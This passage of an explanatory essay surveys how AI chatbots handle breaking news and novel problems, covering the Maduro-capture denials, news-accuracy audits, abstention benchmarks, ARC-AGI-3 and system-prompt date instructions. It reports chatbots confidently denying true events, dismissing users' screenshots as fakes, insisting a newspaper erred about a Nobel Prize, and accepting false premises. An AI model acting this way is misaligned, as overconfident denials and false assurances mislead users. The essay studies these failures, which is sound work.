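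CJR calls Perplexity's reply technically accurate because it described Maduro as president as of late 2025. That seems too generous, since the reply also included an undated claim that no invasion had led to his capture.

On 5 January, the researchers who wrote the CJR article, from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, asked ChatGPT the same question again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they infer that the earlier error came from the decision about when to search. An old training cutoff would have produced the same wrong answer both times.

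OpenAI could have changed something else in the meantime. Marcus got correct answers only a couple of hours after reading about the error and suspected a quick patch. But a single fix doesn't explain other accounts. The Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that ChatGPT denied the attack for almost the whole day and dismissed users' screenshots of the news as fakes or rumours. On 5 January, the Indian outlet Republic World (2026) published a comparison of four assistants. Most gave accurate answers, but ChatGPT's was still ambiguous and somewhat misleading. Routing that triggers a search only some of the time would explain this pattern better than one fix for everybody. Levante-EMV suggests that free accounts are more likely to skip the search, which could account for some of the differences between users.

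Perplexity's explanation also concerns routing. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. He didn't say what triggered the flag. If it was the strangeness of the claim, the system would tend to give fewer resources to the questions that most need a careful search.

WIRED described the wrong answers as expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff. The Tow Center's researchers object that these companies advertise live search as the solution to outdated training data, so it is a product defect when an assistant fails to search for the answer to a plain question about current events.

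### A Nobel Prize that ChatGPT denied

Three days after the raid, Earp did the searching himself and still got a denial from ChatGPT 5.2. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), he recounts asking it why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had received the Nobel Peace Prize, which she won in October 2025. ChatGPT replied that she hadn't received it, and that he was probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament human-rights award that she shared in 2024.

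Earp then pasted in a sentence from the *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel Prize. ChatGPT replied that the newspaper had made an error, perhaps by confusing the two awards, and should publish a correction. By his account, it kept denying that she had won the prize as he pushed back.

Here the evidence was already in the context, so ChatGPT failed at the fourth step, judging it. In most experiments with planted passages, a single plausible sentence is enough to change a model's answer. One likely difference is that ChatGPT had already committed to an answer, which also made GPT-5.5 somewhat more resistant in the two-turn test. Machado had won the Sakharov Prize, which probably made things worse by giving the model a ready explanation for why a reputable newspaper might print something false. A search for the Nobel Committee's own announcement would have ruled out that explanation.

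### Six chatbots on same-day news

These cases don't show how often chatbots get the news wrong. To measure that, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per region. Each question was about a detail such as a figure, date or quotation, and had five possible answers. All six chatbots had web search switched on and answered at the same time, which gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

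In a separate test, the researchers gave four chatbots 100 questions each about American and Canadian news, with a detail in each question changed so that it rested on a false premise. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but one of the listed answers was the news article's description of the nine dead. Each question had a sixth option, that there was too little information to answer, which counted as correct.

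| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Answers citing the BBC | Correct on false-premise questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

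These are good results on ordinary questions. Earlier systems with retrieval got about 60% on a comparable English-language news quiz in 2022 and the low 80s by 2024. But having five answers to choose from helps the chatbots. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without the options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70–71% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

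The first step was also easier in the audit than in normal use, because the prompts included the date ("Today is February 10, 2026"), a strong hint that the question needs a search. Someone who asks only whether the United States has captured Maduro gives no such hint, so we can learn little from the audit about the failure that the Tow Center's researchers identified.

It does show what a missed search costs. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the American and Canadian questions with search off, and accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. If an assistant searches for a share s of questions, its overall accuracy is roughly:

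$$A = s\,A_{\text{search}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{no search}}$$

On 25 questions a day, Grok 4 averaged 0.8 errors with search (96.8% accuracy) and 12.2 without (51.2%). If it skipped the search for one question in ten, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 96.8% + 0.1 × 51.2%, or about 92%. The loss looks small because a model can often guess the right option from what it knows about a continuing story. For an event as unexpected as Maduro's capture, nearly every skipped search would produce a wrong answer.

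### Where the errors came from

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot found no page that was relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right subject with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. These shares are approximate, since all three models agreed on the cause only 54.5% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the search terms and the choice of source depend partly on the chatbot's model, so the search engine isn't responsible for all the retrieval errors.

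The Hindi results show how the second and third steps can fail together. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79.3%, against 88.9–91.3% in the other five regions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), written by two of the researchers, reports that even with GPT-4o mini excluded, the chatbots got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5–8% elsewhere. The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their searches often led to English pages, and English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but one model answered 10% after finding an English industry site that gave 10–12%.

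Some of these errors are disagreements between sources. The scoring treats the BBC's figure as correct, and a person who looked up the sailors independently might also answer 10%. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search engines towards English results. BBC Hindi also runs more local stories, and the chatbots did worse on local stories in every region.

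Access to publishers also affects which sources an assistant cites. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, so a company that obeys the restrictions has to find the same facts elsewhere. Claude still got 90.4% of the questions right without citing the BBC once, so other outlets had most of the answers. Stanford HAI warns that differences in citation reflect companies' crawling policies as well as the quality of their search.

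The causes of the errors also allow a rough estimate of how often the chatbots disbelieved what they found. In 8.2% of all errors, the model had retrieved evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro this share was 21.2%, more than twice that of any other chatbot. It got 6.3% of 2,100 questions wrong, so this share amounts to about 28 answers, or 1.3% of the total. The category also includes answers in which a model converted or rounded a figure, so outright disbelief was probably rarer. Gemini 3 Pro stood out, as the users who published its reasoning had suspected, but it seldom rejected routine news. These rates are from February 2026, and most of the chatbots have had newer versions since.

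### Denying true events and accepting false ones

GPT-5 got 85% of the ordinary questions right but only 19% of those with a false premise, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. It accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues think that models take the user's account of an event as given and then look for material that fits it. If so, the error begins with the search query. In its reasoning, Claude flagged 78% of the false premises, but it picked the right option only 46% of the time. Grok flagged fewer but scored higher because its searches often turned up the real facts.

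A model that challenged more premises would do better on this test, but it could also deny more real events. Perplexity's reply about Maduro, for example, challenged a true premise. The audit doesn't score true but surprising premises separately.

The same search results can also lead to both errors. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how fake pictures of the real capture immediately spread online. An assistant that recognised the pictures as fake could wrongly conclude that nobody had captured Maduro, while one that accepted them would be right about the capture but wrong about the details.

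The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) looked for the second kind of error, accepting false material, by asking chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several chatbots responded with misinformation. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and quarrels in the royal family.

Assistants gave some of the false answers after Full Fact had published a correction. Before then, a search might return only pages that repeated the claim, leaving an assistant with little evidence against it. Assistants that gave false answers after the correction was online either didn't find it or didn't use it.

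### The same question every day

If routing varies, the same question should sometimes get different answers on different days. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that tests this. The charity asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's article *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. That comes to about 7,700 answers if it missed no days.

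The chatbots were usually right, and they resisted long-established false claims. Many of the published errors involved changed facts:

- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025, the year of the women's second successive European title, on some days and 2022 on others.
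- Several gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, a rate that the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

The football answers show the problem most clearly. A model that answers 2025 on Sunday and 2022 on Monday can evidently reach the newer fact, by search or from its weights, but doesn't always do so. Inconsistent routing could explain this, but so could random variation in the wording of the answer or in the search results. The problem isn't new. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the Reuters Institute found that ChatGPT's answers to identical news prompts changed over time for reasons users couldn't see.

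Another error came from subtracting one correct figure from another. Asked how many people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526 and answered 12,210. The total included 1 August, so the answer covered one day too many. According to TRT Haber, Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was tone, because correct, outdated and premature answers sounded equally confident.

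### Invented news that no model could remember

The later steps are hard to isolate with real news, because a model may already know part of the story and its makers may train its successor on the rest. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using invented news. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, with 1,800 articles about them. The researchers had GPT-4o propose several incompatible next events at each stage and chose one at random, to keep it from retelling real events under new names. They also checked the invented names against Wikipedia.

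A model receives a set of articles, a question and seven options, one of which is that the question has no answer. The researchers know the article and sentence each question depends on, so they can remove that article and ask again. They also make small changes to the questions. In one set of articles, a blogger doubts that a food company's certification programme is strong enough to fix the company's problems. An altered question asks what she doubted about the programme's cost, which she never discussed.

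The test has 1,157 questions with an answer and 4,802 without one. A model that always chose "unanswerable" would score 81% overall, so the two kinds of question need separate scores. Three people checked a sample of 350, and the majority judgement matched the intended answer 94% of the time, though individual judgements varied a lot.

In early 2025, Glockner and colleagues found that models often missed small mismatches between a question and the articles provided with it. When a necessary article was missing, the models tended to guess from the others instead of declining to answer. They could not have learned the missing fact in training, so the errors came from how they judged the articles and answered. Because the test gives models the articles, it doesn't measure whether an assistant would have searched for them.

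### Related pages without the answer

During breaking news, a search will often return many pages about the country and the people involved but none about the event. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) reproduced this situation in *DECLINECRAFT* using the computer game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding new items. They built a searchable copy of the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, then wrote 700 questions answerable from that copy and 300 about things that appeared only on later pages.

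One of the 300 questions is how much protection copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4 points, but the old wiki covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the pages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and so gave 0 points, then offered the figure for golden armour. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and don't count it as abstention. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it denied that Maduro had been captured.

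They tested 27 models and ran 13 of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 40 configurations. The table shows the averages.

| | Correct abstention, no answer available | Accuracy, answer available |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| One search, then up to two more if the model asks | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search helped with both kinds of question. It raised correct abstention by a statistically significant amount in 38 of the 40 configurations, even though the pages didn't contain the answer. A list of armours without copper seems to make the gap easier to notice.

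Searching again undid part of this gain. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered correct abstention by 10.0. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the extra searches are worthwhile only when fewer than about 7% of questions lack an answer (0.8/10.8), and that share is probably much higher in the first hours of a news story. With more pages, the model seems to have more material that it can mistake for an answer. When asked about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search, but after further searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention, so the follow-up queries may matter less than the amount of text.

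Without search, written reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models and raised it in none, mostly by turning admissions of ignorance into denials. With search, the effect varied by model. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to how well a model abstained. Training a small model specifically to abstain raised its correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the questions that had an answer.

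The results come from one game's wiki, and some depend on how premise denials are scored. Counting them as abstentions changes the findings about reasoning and release date, but not those about search. Thakur and colleagues also didn't tell the models that the game might contain items newer than their information, or test whether telling them would reduce the denials.

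## How this compares with tests of generalisation on new problems

Marcus treats ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture as a symptom of a general weakness. He argues that language models correlate words from their training text but have no stable picture of the world that they can revise. On this view, a model should be unreliable whenever it meets something new. He calls it laughable to plot strategy with one in a fast-changing war. He also thinks that companies hide the problem by quietly patching each failure as it comes up.

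If a single weakness causes all these failures, models that fail on this week's news should also fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and should improve on both together. Researchers have tested models on unfamiliar problems for years. The early results mostly support Marcus, but those from 2026 mostly don't.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models could do fairly well and changed one of the usual conditions in each. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for the conditions. For ordinary addition, w includes the assumption that numbers are in base 10. A model that has learned addition in general should do about as well in base 9, provided the prompt names the base and the sums are equally hard.

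Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gives the example 75 + 48:

1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four ones. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve, which is one nine and three ones. Write 3 and carry 1.
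3. The answer is 134. A model that slips back into base 10 will answer 123.

The table shows the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when Wu and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. For the first row, they checked that the model understood the instruction by asking it only for the number that comes after a given one.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
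| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Two-digit addition after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted base 9 correctly but still got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. How often a task appears in training text therefore seems to have mattered more than how much it differs from the usual one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) similarly tries to explain language models through the task they are trained to do, which is to predict text.

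Other changes had even larger effects. GPT-4 worked out the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when it was told that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at placing objects from compass directions fell from 98% to 9% when the prompt rotated the directions by 180 degrees, although it passed the comprehension check for the rotated directions every time.

The results with worked examples are evidence against the view that GPT-4 only recites what it learned. With 16 examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% without any change to its weights, so it could carry out most of the procedure once the prompt showed how. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, but they also conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

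An altered task may also be harder for reasons unrelated to novelty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) makes a similar objection to tests with a shuffled alphabet. To continue a letter pattern in these tests, a model has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. The paper attributes the failures to difficulty with counting, not to an inability to see the analogy.

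Later models do much better on unusual number bases. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a test that varied the base. But *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a mistake by DeepSeek-V3, which got one digit wrong when adding 411 and 421200 in base 5, giving 422211 instead of 422111. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), OpenAI's o3 recognised a disguised request to add 34825 and 6071 but answered 9496 instead of 40896. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

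### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. Because the problems are public and never change, a model may have learned some of the answers. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turns the problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that these superficial changes significantly reduced accuracy.

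Adding irrelevant information reduced performance more. Suppose a problem asks how many loaves a baker sold over two days and mentions that three of them were slightly burnt. A model that subtracts the three has reacted to a familiar pattern instead of the question. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports that one such clause reduced performance by up to 65% in Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests.

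The effect of new names and numbers now looks weaker than it first did. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant drop in performance in only eight. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in several of those eight. The remaining failures had different causes, including weak arithmetic and losing track of which value belonged to which quantity, so one general weakness is unlikely to explain them all.

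Small models still have trouble with the templates. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) tested three models with between 4 and 8 billion weights, and all of them scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Training that focused on how the quantities in a problem relate to each other raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM-Symbolic score from 52.9% to 79.6%, while ordinary training on worked solutions raised it to 70.7%. The weakness therefore depends at least partly on what developers train a model to do.

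### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a more demanding test of novelty. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the paper that introduced it.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

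| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The model has only its context to store what it finds out about a game, so if the harness discards its reasoning, it loses whatever it didn't write down.

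TNW also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% comes from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times as high.

Astra won efficiently rather than by trying everything. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among the people who finished it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems in this way.

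How Astra played also bears on Marcus's reason for his view. Astra noted where objects were, what each mechanism did and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, it began a maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. That looks a lot like a revisable model of a small world, although Astra built it in text and code rather than in its weights.

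Marcus could reply that he is talking about "pure" language models, without tools or other additions. His claim about the news would then be nearly true by definition, because weights alone can't contain an event from after training. But it would no longer apply to assistants that can search, or even to a model that keeps its own notes.

The games are still much simpler than the real world. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, and it doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of artificial general intelligence.

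Results in mathematics have improved too. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of advanced problems, and says the model has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Benchmark problems have known answers, so a score near 100% doesn't imply similar success on open problems, which may have no solution within reach.

### What a score means if the answers may have leaked

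A high score is evidence of generalisation only if the problems were new to the model. ARC-AGI-3 had been out for at least a month before Astra's stated cutoff of 30 April 2026, so the training data could include its public games and discussions of them. The scores above come from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so copied answers are unlikely to explain them. But a developer can build similar games and use them in reinforcement learning. This isn't cheating, since people also get better at puzzles with practice. If Astra was trained this way, though, its score measures how well it plays new games of a type it has practised, while ARC Prize's human players may have been seeing such games for the first time.

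A model may have memorised an answer and also be able to work it out. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated recall from calculation by changing the details of problems. One of their GSM8K problems asks for the average length of six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160 (12 × 80 ÷ 6). They rewrote it as five notebooks in a 15-inch stack with 90 pages to the inch, which gives 270. They then made the models answer without writing out their reasoning. A model that has memorised the first answer should do better on the original than on the rewritten version.

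They tried this on two small mathematics models whose developers had confirmed training them on problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH set. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math got 49.3% of the original MATH problems right but only 31.3% of the rewritten ones. DeepSeek-Math got 37.3% and 20.4%. On GSM1K, a set similar to GSM8K but published after both models' cutoffs, neither model did significantly better on the originals.

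When the models could reason as usual, the difference between their scores on the original and rewritten problems disappeared. Lan and colleagues correctly conclude that reasoning hides contamination. The result also suggests that memorised answers added little to these models' normal scores, so contamination doesn't prove that a model can't do the task.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much leaked information can raise a score when reasoning can't help at all. The experiment works as follows:

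1. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks needs one missing value, such as the threshold in a filter. The model sees four options and a code. A private registry says which option belongs to the code, and nothing in the task gives it away.
2. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. One learned the registry entries for half of the tasks, and the other learned the entries for the remaining half.
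3. The model attempted every task with each adapter in turn. The difference in accuracy between the adapter that had learned the entry and the one that hadn't is the effect of exposure.

Without exposure, accuracy was between 24.7% and 25.0%, almost exactly what guessing among four options would give. Exposure raised it by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points. The largest gain, for Gemma 4 31B on database queries, is what the model would achieve by recalling about one entry in seven and guessing the rest. Rewording the tasks left the gains almost unchanged. When Singh renamed the tables and fields, the gains were still between 2.8 and 5.6 points, so exposure to a leaked question can still raise accuracy after the question is rewritten.

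These figures can't be used to correct another benchmark's scores, because the gains depend on how Singh trained and applied the adapters. Singh repeated each entry many times in training and then applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength.

Comparing questions from before and after a model's cutoff is a more common check for contamination, but it has problems of its own. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) contains 480 questions about professional rules and procedures, based on the websites of regulators and professional bodies. Fourteen of the 15 models tested did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after their cutoff as on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on the later questions and 59.6% on the earlier ones.

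If the models had mainly relied on memorised pages, they should have done worse on the later questions. The evidence is thin, though. Krishnan and colleagues could date the sources of only 219 questions, and for 133 of those they used a rough date for the whole website. GPT-5.4 had only three later questions and answered each three times, so its 77.8% is seven right answers out of nine.

A source can also be newer than the fact it contains. One question is about an American limit on veterinarians' exposure to anaesthetic gases, which is 2 parts per million for up to an hour. A page published this year can repeat a limit that has been in force for decades, and a model could have learned it from an older page. The ORQA result is therefore some evidence that models didn't rely on memorised wording, but it doesn't show that they can correctly answer questions about events after their training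 cutoff.

### Facts that reasoning can't supply

LeakScale's unexposed models show what makes a new fact different from a new problem. The best accuracy that any model could reach without a document is:

$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_y P(y \mid q, K)\right]$$

Here q is a question, y is a possible answer, K is everything the model learned in training, and E is the average over questions. The formula describes an ideal reasoner that always picks the most probable answer. For addition in base 9, the question and the rules of arithmetic determine the answer, so the maximum is 100%. For the registry entries, it is 25%. For the winner of a later World Cup, it is the favourite's chance of winning, perhaps 20%.

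Better reasoning can bring a model closer to this maximum but not past it. GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 left plenty of room for improvement, and later models scored higher. A model that already names the World Cup favourite every time needs outside evidence to do better. Krishnan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they added web search, which raised the best models' scores from about 60% to between 78% and 80%. One question was about boarding pay for GoJet flight attendants after a delay. The answer is in the company's labour agreement, and nobody could work it out from general principles.

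The two kinds of task also differ in how a model can check its answer. It can check a sum in base 9 by converting the numbers to base 10, where 75 and 48 become 68 and 44 and add up to 112, which is 134 in base 9. A report of a raid can be consistent and still false, so the model has to look for other sources.

Training probably widens the difference. A developer can generate any number of new sums or games and have a program score the answers. Producing realistic surprises with a reliable record of which reports were true is harder. This may be why progress on the two kinds of novelty has been uneven. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was over 100 times the best score at the benchmark's release, but in Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test, newer models weren't significantly better at abstaining. That test didn't include Astra, so the comparison is only suggestive.

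This evidence goes against the general form of Marcus's claim, because a model that learns the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people doesn't fail at everything new. He is right that trained weights don't include later events, and the 2023 tests with altered tasks show that models of that period often fell back on familiar procedures. But when a model wrongly denies a recent event, that doesn't by itself show it would fail at an unfamiliar problem, because it may not have searched for the news.

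### Where the distinction breaks down

Many new problems also conflict with something the model has learned. In base 9, 5 + 8 is written as 14, but the training text almost always gives the answer as 13. GPT-4's failure in base 9 therefore partly resembles naming last year's iPhone as the newest. Llama 3.1 8B had similar trouble when Minder and colleagues redefined 5 + 1 as 8 and asked for a calculation that used the result.

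One task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* resembles reasoning about breaking news even more closely. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. When they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense but kept the logic the same, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. A model faces the same difficulty when it has to work out what follows from a report of a startling event. Skill at this task might therefore help a model handle surprising news, even if skill at ordinary mathematics doesn't.

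The ARC-AGI-3 games also blur the distinction, because they are full of facts that nobody could deduce. A player has to press buttons to find out which one turns a mechanism. Astra evidently accepted such observations and used them to plan. They are easier to accept than news, however, because Astra could press the button again and had no earlier belief about what the button did. A news event happens once, usually where the model can't observe it, so the model has only other people's accounts.

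A model can also work out some facts about the period after its training data ends, such as the date of a holiday. Deciding whether to believe a report depends partly on reasoning too, for example about whether other outlets would have covered the event by now or whether a forger would have got a minor detail right. A model that reasons better should judge reports better, but it would still need a realistic starting probability that the documents are staged, as in the earlier Bayes example.

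## What reduces the failure and what it costs

Better reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. Developers can put newer facts in the prompt, train the model further, or change pretraining so that the model relies more on the documents it receives. Each method has drawbacks, and most also make the model more likely to accept false information.

### Dates and notes in the system prompt

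The cheapest remedy is to tell the model today's date and where its knowledge ends, since it needs both to judge whether it could have missed something. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the text that the company uses in its chat apps. It puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at June 2026, and software fills in the current date. It then tells the model how to handle different questions:

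- If someone asks who holds an office, the model should give the last name it learned, add that this may be out of date, and suggest a web search.
- If someone mentions an event after June 2026 and the model can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny the event.
- If it has no real basis for a name or figure, it should say that it doesn't know.

A model that followed the second instruction wouldn't have denied Maduro's capture, but it has to recognise when the instruction applies. In Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), a collection of earlier versions, the January 2026 instruction for Claude Opus 4.5 covers news that "occurred after" the cutoff. The February version for Opus 4.6 covers news that "occurred or might have occurred" after it. This change is useful because, under the older wording, a model that thought a report was false could conclude that no event had occurred, so the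 instruction didn't apply.

Developers can also add important facts one by one. The Opus 4.6 prompt includes a note that Donald Trump won the 2024 election and is president. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump won, because of its cutoff and what it had learned about his false claim to have won in 2020. The cutoff can't be the whole reason, since Anthropic said the model's knowledge was reliable up to May 2025, four months after the inauguration. The training data may have included too little about recent months to outweigh the older material.

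Notes in a prompt go out of date too. In April 2026, the prompt for Opus 4.7 called it Anthropic's most advanced model. A later version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, places the model in an earlier generation and lists its successors. If Anthropic hadn't revised the prompt, the note would have caused the error that such notes are meant to prevent. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic adds to one notice a warning that things may have changed since, and tells the model to look for newer information if it can search.

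These prompts also apply to only some users. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text is one version, used in some chats with web search off, and its updates don't apply to the API. Other companies that build on the model through the API have to supply the date and the instructions themselves.

Anthropic's pages give the wording but no test of how well it works. The best measurement so far comes from Wallat and colleagues, whose date prompt helped GPT-OSS-20B accept true updates but did not help it reject false claims. A date helps only if the model treats it as the current date. In the November 2025 case, Gemini 3 had the right date in its system prompt but treated it as a future date.

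Stating a cutoff in the prompt could also suppress knowledge, since GPT-4o's answer about Biden and Xi changed with the stated cutoff. Telling a model to neither confirm nor deny later events could have a similar effect if it has learned about events after the stated date.

### Continued training and forgetting

Developers can put newer facts into the weights by training the model on newer text, but this risks catastrophic forgetting. They usually protect against it with replay, mixing some of the old training data in with the new.

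*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) measured this trade-off on a small scale. Shepard trained a "cartridge", a compact memory that a model reads in place of the original documents, and left the weights of the model itself (Llama 3.1 8B) unchanged. The cartridge initially covered one patient's medical record. Shepard then added 13 more patients' records through further training, one at a time, and tested the cartridge on 280 questions about all 14.

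| Method | Accuracy after the 13th record | Cost of the 13th update, compared with starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0% | none |
| New record only | 37.5% | about one fifteenth |
| New record and half of the old data | 51.8% | about half |
| New record and all of the old data | 52.5% | about 6% more |
| Trained again from the beginning | 46.4% | the same |

Training only on the new record took little compute, but after 13 rounds it performed no measurably better than never updating. The last three methods may be equally good, because 280 questions are too few to separate them. Half of the old data was therefore the smallest amount that Shepard found to work, and nobody tested amounts between none and half. A cartridge is much smaller than a model's full set of weights, so the exact proportions may not apply to a full model. But if a full model needed nearly this much replay,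 frequent updates would take a great deal of compute.

### Why an edited fact may not reach its consequences

Knowledge editing tries to avoid this expense by changing one fact directly. It relies on the disputed idea that feed-forward blocks store facts, much like a lookup table. In the simplest version, a matrix W turns a key k, the network's internal pattern for a subject such as Juan Soto, into a value that leads to the answer. The smallest change that makes k produce a new value v* is:

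$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

For any other key k′, the output changes by:

$$\Delta W\,k' = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}$$

The fraction measures how much the other key resembles the edited one, from 0 for an unrelated key to 1 for the same key. Suppose someone edits Soto's team to the New York Mets. A question that starts with Soto uses the edited key and gets the new answer. A question about who plays in the Mets' outfield starts with a different key, so the edit may hardly affect it. The model can even get Soto's home stadium wrong, because the training text may have linked him directly with his old team's stadium.

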